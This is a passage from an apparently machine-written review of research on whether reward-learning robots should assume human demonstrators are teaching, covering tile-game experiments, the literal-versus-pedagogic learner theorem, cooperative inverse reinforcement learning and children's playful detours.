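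One goal was up and to the right, and another was in the lower right corner. Walking right first could lead to either, so someone who wants the upper goal makes the destination clearer by walking up first. Ho and colleagues counted the disambiguating entries to two of the three goals, with three trials for each. The average was 1.82 out of 3 in Show and 1.05 in Do.

People in the Show condition took the clearer route on about 61% of trials, even though it added little information because their partner would have known the goal anyway once they arrived. People in the Do condition, who had nobody to inform, took it on 35%. Seeing someone take the clearer route once is therefore weak evidence that they are teaching.

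The model predicted no difference between the groups for the goal in the lower right corner. But Ho and colleagues noticed in the plotted paths that people in Show seemed to swerve more, and a test confirmed it. People in Show changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, against 0.26 in Do. Perhaps they swerved so they could then move "directly" at the goal. This result is less secure than the main one because the researchers ran the test after noticing the pattern, but it suggests that real teachers use strategies the model doesn't cover.

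### Safe and dangerous tiles

Ho and colleagues had another 60 people play a game on a grid of coloured tiles, and got usable data from 58. White tiles were worth nothing, and a yellow tile was worth 10 points and ended the round. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2), which gives eight possible reward functions. Everyone practised with all eight, then learned before each round which colours were safe. People in the Show condition also knew that a partner would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus.

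People in Do took efficient routes. People in Show wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours. They revisited an average of 1.38 states, against 0.10 in Do. (The reported test statistic is about half of what these averages and their standard errors imply, so one of the figures may be misprinted, but the difference is significant either way.)

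The two groups won the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. A learner could not have told from the score alone that anyone was doing more than the task.

Ho and colleagues fitted both models to both groups. The teacher model explained the Show paths better than the doer model did, even when they allowed the doer as much random error as it needed, so people in Show were not simply careless. *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching* reports that pianists who were teaching a particular technique exaggerated that technique, compared with an expressive performance of the same music, and did not just slow down or exaggerate everything.

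### How a loop can look like a liking

A calculation shows why people can teach with loops and how loops could mislead. Suppose a person can step onto an orange tile or an equally convenient white one. If orange is safe, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives each choice a 50% chance. If stepping onto orange loses the person 2 points, the chance of choosing it falls to 12%. One step onto orange therefore favours "safe" over "dangerous" by about 4 to 1, and three steps favour it by about 74 to 1.

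Suppose the learner also considers that orange might be worth 2 points. The chance of stepping on orange would then be 88%, so each step favours "worth 2 points" over "safe" by about 1.8 to 1, and three steps favour it by 5.5 to 1. The teacher meant to show that orange does no harm, but the learner concludes that orange is worth points and would go out of its way to step on orange tiles on a new grid.

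The partners in the game could not have made this mistake, because they knew that a coloured tile was worth either 0 or minus 2. A robot in a kitchen usually does not know the possible rewards in advance. If someone crosses a mat three times to show the robot that it is safe to walk on, the robot has to consider that people might enjoy crossing it.

### What a standard algorithm learned

A demonstrator's intention to teach can make the task reward easier to infer, even for an algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task. Ho and colleagues gave the recorded paths to a standard algorithm of this kind, maximum-likelihood IRL, which searches for the value of each colour that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. It came closer to the true values when it learned from Show paths than when it learned from Do paths. The same was true of paths that the two models generated.

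This makes sense because efficient paths leave out a lot of information about the reward. A doer who crosses only white tiles may be avoiding orange ones or may not need to cross them. A teacher can step on an orange tile to show that orange doesn't need to be avoided.

Ho and colleagues did not let the algorithm give a positive value to any tile except the goal. This rules out the error in the calculation above, because the algorithm could never infer that someone likes orange. The experiment therefore shows that teaching can help a naive learner when the designer has specified in advance that coloured tiles are at best neutral. It doesn't show that the benefit would remain without that restriction.

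The following account of when teaching should help a naive learner in general rests on argument rather than data. The teacher in the model plans for an observer who takes every action at face value. Teaching should help if the real learner does the same and considers the same possible rewards, because it then matches the observer the teacher planned for. Teaching should go wrong if the learner considers rewards that the teacher has not thought of, as with the liking for orange.

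A literal learner is also likely to go wrong when signaling takes effort. Loops in the tile game carried no penalty, so a literal learner had little to explain. In a kitchen, every extra step takes effort, and the learner may explain that effort by inferring a reward along the way, as in the window calculation.

Teaching signals probably cause the worst errors in reward inference when they work only if the learner recognises them as signals. In *Exploring the Difference between Solving and Teaching in Sensorimotor Tasks* (Bied and Chetouani, 2020), people first solved a maze and then demonstrated it for a robot. While teaching, they could also give negative demonstrations, which showed how not to solve it. Other people who later watched the recordings rated the teaching demonstrations informative more often than the ordinary solutions, and the negative demonstrations more often than the positive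 ones. These raters were human, whereas a literal learner given an unlabelled negative demonstration would treat the wrong route as evidence of what the person wanted.

Other researchers have since used the data from the tile game to examine whether a learner does better by assuming that it is being taught.

### Observers who know that someone is showing

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, revised the model so that the teacher aims both to do well in the task and to change what the observer believes. The teacher therefore has to weigh signalling against task performance. They fitted the new model to tile-game data that match the earlier experiment in design and numbers, so this is probably a better analysis of the same behaviour, not a replication. Adding the aim of changing beliefs greatly improved the explanation of the Show paths, but not significantly that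 of the Do paths (p = 0.15).

They then recruited new participants as observers. The observers saw paths from a pool of 464, half from Do demonstrators and half from Show, and judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous. Some were told beforehand that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, and the others were not. This design separates the effect of the demonstrator's behaviour from the effect of the observer knowing that the demonstrator is teaching.

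Show paths multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, and being told multiplied them by about 1.14. Ho and colleagues describe these as increases in accuracy, but they are odds ratios from a logistic regression, and the changes in accuracy are smaller than the ratios suggest. If an observer was initially correct 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), a Show path would raise that to about 86%, and being told would raise it to 82%.

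Telling observers that they were being taught raised their confidence by 3.6 points on the rating scale, about as much as seeing a Show path did (3.3 points), but it improved their judgements much less. There was no sign that this information helped more when it was true than when it was false, as it was for observers who saw a Do path. The study found no significant interaction between the information and the type of path, in either accuracy or confidence.

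A further experiment made teaching risky. Eighty people crossed a grid where each step cost 1 point, red tiles cost 10, and green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried a player over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three times in four and weak ones one time in four, and the type varied between rounds. People in Show knew that a partner would have to say whether the jumpers were strong or weak. They jumped more often than people in Do, and more of their jumps risked landing on red.

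Ho and colleagues take the risky jumps as strong evidence that people plan around an observer who thinks about their intentions. A partner who only counted successful jumps would learn as much from safe ones, so a risky jump is a sensible signal only if the partner will reason that nobody would try it with weak jumpers. The same jumps could mislead a learner that doesn't account for the teaching. If it also had to infer the penalty for red tiles, it might underestimate that penalty.

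When 320 observers watched these games, Show paths more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers about the communication had no effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that telling them could add little because there were only two possible answers and the Show paths were already much clearer. For adults, a teacher's choice of path seems to matter more than whether the observer knows the path is meant to teach, though some studies of children find a large effect of the communicative setting.

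Ho and colleagues also simulated an observer that had to infer from the path whether it was watching a doer or a teacher. The observer gave teaching a higher probability for the Show paths in both games, but the differences were modest (coefficients of 0.09 for the tiles and 0.17 for the jumpers, on a scale from 0 to 1). A learner can therefore get some evidence of a teaching motive from the behaviour itself, but in such short games it will often stay unsure.

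### Teachers who simply do the task well

Some people who teach by demonstration do the task well, without exaggerating. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people as teachers and learners in a game where some coloured shapes gained a point and others lost one. After each of the learner's turns, the teacher could replay the level while the learner watched. In the second of two experiments, most teachers taught by playing well, and 75% of these demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) earned the highest possible score.

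This conflicts with the tile game less than it seems to, because people in Show won as many points there as people in Do. Teachers can signal and still get a perfect score if the signals don't lose them any points. In one level, teachers collected all five good shapes in a corner and then moved as far as they could towards the next best corner, which they had no time to reach. Those last moves earned no points but showed the learner where to go next.

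Sumers and colleagues found that when the rule for which shapes were good was more complex, learners who saw demonstrations did worse than learners who received written messages. Those who saw demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one.

### Teaching machines

People also change their movements when they teach a machine, but not in quite the same way. In *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers*, Herberg, Saylor and colleagues (2008) asked 36 adults to demonstrate, without speaking, how to sort cards, tie a shoe and solve a small puzzle. They did this for three imagined pupils, each represented by a photograph: an adult from an Amazonian tribe, a three-year-old, and a computer that could see and had a robotic arm.

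When demonstrating for the computer, people made wider and faster movements with more abrupt pauses, though the overall difference in movement fell just short of statistical significance. They also looked and pointed at things less, repeated fewer steps and made fewer deliberate mistakes. Herberg and colleagues note that these are the signals an observer has to interpret. A repeated step means that the step is important, not that the observer should do it twice.

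That result is encouraging for the use of literal learners, since people seem to drop the signals that such a learner would misread. But these participants had read that the computer was a program that takes in visual information. People who are used to talking to machines may expect more of them and go back to using repetitions and deliberate mistakes.

Later work with robots found similar emphasis. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, people demonstrated some actions where only the result mattered and others where the manner of moving mattered. Demonstrations of the second kind took longer (9.8 seconds on average, against 6.6) and involved faster, rounder and wider movements, though the actions themselves were different, which may explain part of the gap. The robot's feedback also influenced how people demonstrated.

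Recent studies have mostly tested whether machines can learn well from people's demonstrations. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026), 20 people with no robotics background demonstrated how to grasp and lift a block. All the demonstrations succeeded when the researchers replayed them on the robot, but a robot that learned from 30 of them lifted a prism on only about 15% of attempts.

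Ten of the participants then practised with a headset that showed them a corridor for the hand, the right grip and a suitable speed. The other ten practised just as much without these cues. When everyone demonstrated again without help, robots taught by the first group succeeded on 75% of attempts, while those taught by the second group still succeeded on 15%. Two months later, the first group was still ahead on new tasks.

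The training taught people to be consistent. In a simulation with scripted demonstrations, Sun and colleagues got 87.5% success at grasping when the path, grip and timing stayed the same, and 10% or less when any one of them varied. Their robot copies movements and infers no reward, and the study has no Do group, so it can't show whether people exaggerate for robots. But it suggests that good teaching depends on the kind of learner. In the tile game, people helped an IRL algorithm by visiting a variety of tiles. The same variety would probably hurt a learner that copies, unless it came in a few clear patterns. For example, the trained group could demonstrate two routes round an obstacle, and the robot learned to use both.

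In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) asked people for examples that would teach a computer six programming concepts, such as finding the largest number in a list. The researchers gave the examples to five systems that write programs from inputs and outputs. The examples were typically too few or too uninformative for a system to learn an accurate program.

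Teaching a machine is difficult partly because people can't see what it has already learned. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had a robot use its gaze to indicate its guess at the next step, and found that this feedback can improve teaching. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, report that guidance based on a model of the learner made people's teaching roughly 170 to 180% more efficient than unguided teaching.

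In *Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025), a study with 12 participants, people without guidance gave demonstrations where the robot failed. When a display showed them where outcomes differed most from the robot's predictions, they gave demonstrations there instead. The task was the same, so a learner that inferred what people value from where they gave demonstrations would have drawn different conclusions depending on the display.

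## Whether a learner should assume that it is being taught

A robot that watches a person do a task usually can't tell whether the person is teaching. A literal learner assumes that the person is only doing the task, while a pedagogic learner assumes that the person is doing it in a way meant to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption does more harm when it is wrong, and concluded that it is safer to assume that the person is not teaching. Other researchers have built robots that assume the person is teaching, with good results in simulation.

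### Grass and pavement

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to find out whether walking on the grass is too. If the grass is forbidden, everyone keeps to the pavement. If it is allowed, a doer walks on grass or pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed and sees someone keep to the pavement. A doer would do this half the time if the grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden. A literal learner therefore gives "allowed" a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one in three. A pedagogic learner gives it zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

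If the person is a teacher, the literal learner concludes too little, since it still gives a one-in-three chance that the grass is allowed, which the teacher has just ruled out. The pedagogic learner concludes too much if the person is a doer. A doer takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and the learner then becomes certain that it is forbidden. The learner can't recover from this mistake. If the same person crosses the grass the next day, it has no explanation left, because it has excluded "allowed" and nobody in its model walks on forbidden grass.

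The table gives the squared error in the learner's probability for each combination, averaged over the two possible rules about the grass.

| | Person is only walking | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Pedagogic learner | 0.250 | 0 |

The pedagogic learner has both the best result and the worst. (If the robot only had to name the likelier rule, both learners would say "forbidden" after a walk on the pavement. The difference matters when the robot uses the probability, for example to decide whether to ask.)

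### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations come in this order in any game where the person and the robot share one payoff. The payoff can be the accuracy of the robot's inference or the reward it goes on to collect. Write U(person, learner) for the payoff of a combination. Then

U(teacher, pedagogic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(doer, literal) ≥ U(doer, pedagogic)

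The proof uses two definitions. A learner is a best response to a person if no other learner would get a higher payoff with that person. By definition, the literal learner is a best response to the doer, and the pedagogic learner is a best response to the teacher. A teacher is an improving response to the literal learner if the teacher does at least as well with that learner as the doer does, so even a teacher who is far from perfect can qualify.

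Each inequality now takes one step:

1. With a teacher, the pedagogic learner does at least as well as the literal one, because it is a best response to the teacher.
2. With a literal learner, the teacher does at least as well as the doer, because the teacher is an improving response.
3. With a doer, the literal learner does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is a best response to the doer.

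So a literal learner that meets a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic learner that meets a doer.

The proof is simple because most of the result follows from the definitions. They require each learner to have an exactly correct model of the person it expects, and they allow only two kinds of people. They also require that teaching never harms a literal learner, which is doubtful. If a literal learner sees a teacher loop over safe orange tiles and wrongly concludes that the teacher likes them, it would have done better with a doer, and the second inequality fails.

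The theorem compares the two mistakes. It implies that the literal learner's worst case is no worse than the pedagogic learner's, but not that the literal learner is better on average. In the grass example, the literal learner has the smaller expected error only if the probability that the person is teaching is below 60%. A designer who has asked people to teach might reasonably expect a higher probability.

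### The test on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tried both learners on the Do and Show recordings from the tile game. Each learner had to pick the true reward function from eight possibilities. The learners used the Boltzmann model for doers and a model for teachers in which the demonstrator values both points and the observer's belief. Both models and their settings came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018).

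As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with doers than the literal learner did with teachers. The literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with teachers, but not significantly, so the result doesn't show that modelling teaching is harmful when people teach. It does show that, in this game, the pedagogic learner risked doing worse with doers without doing any better with teachers.

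This result contradicts the theorem's first inequality, so the human teachers must have differed from the model of a teacher. When Milli and Dragan replaced them with simulated teachers who followed the model, the pedagogic learner did better, as the theorem predicts.

Some of the people whom the experimenters asked to teach may not have taught. Only 70.0% of them fitted the teacher model better than the doer model, while 89.7% of the people not asked to teach fitted the doer model better. In a simulation where 70% of the "teachers" taught and the rest only did the task, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

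Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and doing from one step to the next. When they assumed that everyone had the same probability of teaching at each step, the best estimate of that probability was one half, and the pedagogic learner was right 97% of the time. When they allowed each person a different probability, the learner's accuracy was again 90%. The estimates for individuals tended towards 0 or 1, so people differed a lot.

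These mixtures explain only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pedagogic learner would have outperformed the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teacher model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal learner is less affected by them.

One of their findings may be a clue. A mixture with only 1% of the other model fitted the teachers' recordings far better than either model alone. The likely reason is that each pure model gives some actions a probability close to zero, and one such action can ruin the fit. The pedagogic learner in the grass example fails in the same way after a single walk on the pavement.

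The literal learner's robustness may also have less to do with teaching than it seems. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, a loss of 2 points made a step about half as likely under the naive observer's temperature of 3, but about a seventh as likely under the teacher model's temperature of 1. If Milli and Dragan's learners inherited these values, the literal learner allowed for more human error, which alone would have made it more robust. A fairer comparison would give both learners the same temperature.

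### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of teachers, the mixture that fitted the recordings much better, but the learner's accuracy did not improve. They point out that a model can be better at predicting behaviour from a known reward and still be worse at inferring the reward from behaviour.

The proof uses an example of nine observations, which can be described as trips. On each trip, a person wants either A or B and takes the left, middle or right route. On three trips the person wanted A, and went left twice and took the middle once. On the other six the person wanted B, and took the middle twice and went right four times. Two models make the following predictions.

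| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Person wants B, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Person wants B, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts the trips better. It matches the recorded frequencies exactly and gives the nine trips a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times model 2's probability of (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

Suppose a learner sees only the route, starts with even odds on A and B, and uses each model to infer what the person wanted. Under both models, left proves A and right proves B, so the models differ only on the three middle trips. With model 1, the middle route is equally likely for A and B, so the learner gives the truth a probability of 1/2 on each trip and (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125, over all three. With model 2, the learner gives A a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3 on each middle trip. One of these trips was for A and two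 were for B, so the product is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, which is higher than with model 1.

(The paper prints the last exponent as 3 instead of 2. This is a slip, and it matters, because the printed product is about 0.099 and would make model 2 worse at both tasks.)

The example works because the learner starts with even odds, which are wrong. The person wanted B on six of the nine trips, and model 2's exaggerated link between B and the middle route happens to compensate for the learner's error. If the learner starts with the correct odds of one to two, model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 scores 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor also gives the better inference. In general, no learner can improve on one whose prior and behavioural model are both correct. The gap that Milli and Dragan describe arises only when something in the learner's assumptions is wrong, which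 is always the case with models of people.

The error in the tile game must lie in the model of behaviour, not the prior, since each person played all eight reward functions. Bayes' rule uses only the ratios of an action's probabilities under different rewards. A model can predict recordings well by capturing habits that are the same under every reward, such as how often people turn or double back, and still get these ratios wrong. The teacher model's better fit to the Show paths is therefore good evidence about how people teach, but it doesn't establish that a robot should use that model for inference.

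### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

One reason for a learner to expect teaching is that people who know a robot is learning from them have a reason to teach it, as Milli and Dragan accept. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning as a two-player game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore gains by learning about the reward and the person gains by teaching, although neither is rewarded directly for doing so. Sharing the person's reward also avoids a confusion in ordinary IRL, where a robot that watches someone make coffee might end up trying to get coffee for itself.

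Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example why a person should sometimes do the task less well. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 points to the person and a staple 0.51. A doer makes two staples, for 1.02 points. A literal robot can infer from this that the person prefers staples, but not by how much, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If the person instead makes one of each, for 1 point, the robot infers that the two are worth the same and makes 50 of each, for 50 points. The person loses 0.02 points on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. If the two values sum to 1, making one of each gives the highest total whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 of a point, or about 0.45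 to 0.55, whereas a doer would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

So when a robot assumes that a person is simply doing the task, the person can sometimes do better by acting differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break this assumption, which the literal learner makes. But the robot in the example benefits from teaching even while it makes the assumption. A pedagogic robot would understand that the person may have a slight preference, and would still make 50 of each.

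Their larger simulation also tested only a literal learner. They drew 500 random reward functions for a grid and had a standard IRL algorithm learn from either an expert or a teacher. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while the teacher visited other rewarding areas too. The algorithm learned better from the teacher on all three measures, and it learned best when it expected a moderate amount of error. A learner that expects almost perfect behaviour can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same best path, and one that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path. These results support the second step of Milli and Dragan's ranking, but they are no evidence for a pedagogic learner.

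*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) changed the learner as well. Its simulated person makes Boltzmann choices, but the value of each action includes its effect on what the robot believes and therefore on how much the robot will help. The robot interprets every action as chosen this way. Because each player's behaviour depends on the other's, the method searches for a pair of policies that are consistent with each other.

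One test used a simulated kitchen where a person wants one of several meals and can't say which. In one case, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions and fails to make the soup. This case is informative because the two robots differ only in how they interpret the person's actions.

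With four possible meals, the cooperative pair made the right one 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a doer paired with a literal robot. When the person made more errors (β = 2.5 instead of 5), success fell to 70% and 38%, and at β = 1 it fell to 29% and 24%. Both the person and the robot differ between the pairs, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from the robot's assumption. The simulated person also behaved exactly as the robot expected, which was not true of Milli and Dragan's real teachers.

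Fisac and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that the person's and robot's policies may fit together in more than one way. If a person can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object, "blue means blue" works, but so does "blue means red", provided both players follow it. A pedagogic robot can therefore be right about a person's motive and still misread the signal. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but it has no special status in the mathematics.

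### Changing the person and the robot separately

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made such games much faster to solve, cutting the time with three recipes from 395 seconds to 0.11. This let them test every combination of person and robot in a cooking game with four recipes. The simulated person either taught or only cooked, with or without random errors, and the robot expected one of these four kinds of behaviour. The table gives the share of games in which the person and robot made the right recipe.

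| What the person did | Robot expected teaching, no errors | Robot expected teaching, some errors | Robot expected only cooking, no errors | Robot expected only cooking, some errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Taught, some errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Only cooked, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Only cooked, some errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

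The person's behaviour affected success much more than the robot's assumption did. Averaged over the four robots, the success rate was above 90% with either kind of teacher, 70% with an accurate cook and 41% with an error-prone cook. Averaged over the four people, three of the robots succeeded in 76 to 77% of games, and the literal robot that expected errors succeeded in 66%.

When the person made errors and the robot expected them, the combinations followed Milli and Dragan's ranking, at 97%, 75%, 48% and 41%. Without errors, the figures were 100%, 100%, 70% and 74%. The last two are in the wrong order, probably by chance, since no robot can do better than an exact best response. A literal robot that expected no errors did as well with teachers as the pedagogic robots did. Expecting errors may have protected the literal learner in the tile game, but it was a handicap here, perhaps because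 the robot had so few moves to learn from.

Malik and colleagues also ran a version in which some of the simulated people had what amounts to a side goal, a bonus of a quarter of a point each time they chose to wait, compared with 1 point for making the right recipe. A teacher in this game can also signal a recipe by waiting, so the bonus could easily have confused the robot. Teams in which the person taught still did much better, and biases and errors harmed them less.

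In a pilot study, 12 people played a two-move version with both robots. The researchers told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that did not. Overall, the student was not significantly more successful (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes and about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they behaved much the same with both robots, which suggests that they taught both.

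This is some evidence for the pedagogic learner with real people, whereas the tile-game result is evidence against it. But ten of the participants had a technical background, the game was very short, and everyone knew in advance what each robot expected. Milli and Dragan's learners interpreted longer recordings by people who were teaching another person and had never heard of the learners.

Learners that assume cooperation have also done well with other kinds of input. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that interprets an ambiguous instruction as part of a shared plan. It was more accurate and more helpful than an assistant that took instructions literally, and its inferences closely matched those of human raters. But an instruction is always an attempt to communicate, so the assistant never had to infer whether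 the person was communicating. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports gains with demonstrations, but its teachers were artificial.

### A learner that stays unsure

A learner can estimate the person's motive along with the reward, instead of assuming in advance whether it is being taught. Ho and colleagues had one simulated observer do this in *Communication in Action*.

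In the grass example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the person being a teacher or a doer. If the grass is allowed, the probability that the person takes the pavement is then 25%, so after one walk on the pavement the robot gives "allowed" a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. Its average squared error is 0.18 with a doer and 0.02 with a teacher. If half the people it meets are teachers, its overall average is 0.10, compared with 0.111 for the literal learner and 0.125 for the pedagogic one.

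The unsure learner can also recover from a surprise. If the person keeps to the pavement one day and crosses the grass the next, the learner concludes that the grass is allowed and the person is a doer, since a teacher would have crossed on the first day. But it learns little about the motive from a single walk. Its estimate of the chance that the person is teaching starts at 50%, and falls to 40% if they use the pavement or rises to 67% if they cross the grass.

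Ho and colleagues gave people's recordings to a literal, a pedagogic and an unsure observer. In the game with the jumper tiles, all three assigned a higher probability to the right answer when the recordings came from people who were teaching than when they came from people who were only playing. The increase was 0.08 for the literal observer, 0.11 for the pedagogic one and 0.09 for the unsure one, so expecting to be taught added only a little to the benefit. These increases don't show which observer was most accurate, because they measure only the difference that teaching made to each one.

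Milli and Dragan's attempt to repair the pedagogic learner is a reason for caution. They gave it a mixture that also allows for people who teach only some of the time, and this did not help. A learner that is unsure whether someone is teaching is protected against assuming the wrong motive, but it can still be wrong about how people teach.

### Helping people to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest keeping the robot a simple learner and making it easier to teach. A literal learner might be easier to teach because people can predict its conclusions more easily.

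A user study in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020) suggests that people find literal learners no easier to teach. Participants chose examples to tell a robot which program they had in mind. With a robot designed to assume that examples were chosen to be helpful, they communicated as efficiently as the ideal speaker it was designed for. With a literal robot, which made no such assumption, they fell significantly short of that standard. The study's explanation is that people naturally expect a listener to consider why they chose an example, and have trouble when it doesn't.

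A literal robot may therefore have to tell people what it needs. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a user study of this approach with a real robot arm and a standard IRL algorithm. In one condition the robot only asks for more demonstrations. In another it first shows what it would do with the reward it has learned so far, and in a third it explains in words which feature of the task it is unsure about. The learner is literal in all three conditions, which differ only in the information given to the teacher. The study compares the rewards the algorithm learns from each set of demonstrations.

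## Experiments on curious, bored, watched and habitual demonstrators

Many people who demonstrate a task do not think about who might be learning from them. They stray from the most direct method because doing so is fun or because the task is dull. Psychologists have tested some of these motives by keeping a task the same and changing only people's reason for straying. The evidence is good for play and curiosity. It is weaker for boredom, which is hard to separate from curiosity, and for showing off and habit, where the experiments show the behaviour more clearly than the motive.

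None of these researchers ran a reward-learning algorithm on their recordings, so each inference attributed to a literal learner is a calculation, not an experimental result. The calculations use the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

### Children who turn an errand into a game

*Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) compared how 38 four- and five-year-olds fetched things to help an adult with how the same children fetched things as a game. In one room, a box of stickers stood at the centre of a spiral of dots on the carpet. The other room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some so high that a child had to stretch or jump to reach them. Each child went to one room to fetch something the adult needed, and to the other to fetch something as a game the adult suggested. Half of the children did the helping task first.

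When helping, 31 of the 38 children (82%) took the easy option, but when playing, 25 (66%) took a harder one, such as following the spiral or going for a pencil on the wall. The difference was as large on their first errand, so the children were not just reacting to the contrast between the two requests. On that errand, 2 of the 19 who started by helping took a harder option, compared with 14 of the 19 who started by playing.

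The inefficient behaviour was orderly. All 13 children who chose a wall pencil during play reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who did not go straight to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral, and the other left it for only a few steps. One child went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back in the box before setting off again. This doesn't look like random error. A child who chose at random at each step whether to stay on the spiral would have about a one in a million chance of staying on it for 20 steps.

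A literal learner that watched the games would therefore look for a reward along the spiral. Since 12 of 19 children took the route to the stickers that required more effort, it would assign that route a value about 0.54 points higher than the direct one, even after subtracting the extra effort. A robot with this reward might follow any dots it found on a carpet. Watching more children would not help much, because most of them picked up the same rule from the room.

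Comparing the games with the errands would be useful to the learner, at least in the sticker room. None of the 19 children who fetched stickers to help took a detour, so the side reward on those trips was close to zero. The comparison is less useful in the pencil room, where 7 of 19 children reached for the wall even when they were helping. In play, 13 of 19 did, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Chu and Schulz suggest that the wall pencils may have been more interesting. A learner that treated every errand as free of side goals would mistake that interest for part of the task.

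### Harder searches

Chu and Schulz then tested whether children also make a search harder for fun. They used two sets of materials. In one, a ball was in either a single drawer or one of 12 drawers on a shelf. In the other, children looked for a button that played music, on a toy with either two buttons or eight. Children first used one set for a practical goal, either getting a ball for a ramp or making a puppet dance. Then they played hide-and-seek with the other set and chose where to play.

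| | Chose the larger space when searching for a purpose | Chose the larger space in play |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, ages 4 and 5 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Repeat, ages 4 and 5 | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Repeat, age 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

Most of the older children knew which search was easier. Before they started to play, the experimenter asked where they would look if they "really wanted" to find the target, and about three quarters chose the smaller space in both experiments. Of those who had just chosen to play in the larger space, 15 of 24 answered correctly in the first experiment, which is not clearly better than guessing, and 21 of 30 did in the repeat. Children who chose the harder toy were again efficient in using it. Of the 22 who pressed at least two of its eight buttons, 18 went round the buttons in order.

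The three-year-olds chose the larger space for both purposes, and only 12 of 29 could say which search was easier. Comparing play with purposeful behaviour works only if demonstrators are efficient when they have a purpose.

A literal learner can also misinterpret a search by attributing it to a false belief. Suppose each drawer takes the same effort to open and the ball is equally likely to be in the single drawer or on the shelf. A child opens 4.25 drawers on average when starting with the single drawer and 9.75 when starting with the shelf. Starting with the shelf saves effort only if the chance that the ball is there exceeds 12 in 13, or about 92%. If a child starts with the shelf, a learner that assumes the child wants the ball as quickly as possible would infer that the child was nearly certain it was there.

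The search experiments are weaker evidence than the errand experiments. The purposeful search always came first, so some children may have wanted a change by the time they played. The experimenter also asked where they would like to play, and hide-and-seek barely works with one drawer, so the task may have changed along with the motive.

In both designs, an adult introduced the idea of playing, so the results show how four- and five-year-olds respond to that suggestion, but not how often they play during a task when nobody suggests it. The errands in Experiment 2 give a rough idea of the range, from none of the children in the sticker room to more than a third in the pencil room. Adults who demonstrate a task for a robot may behave quite differently.

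### Paying to find out

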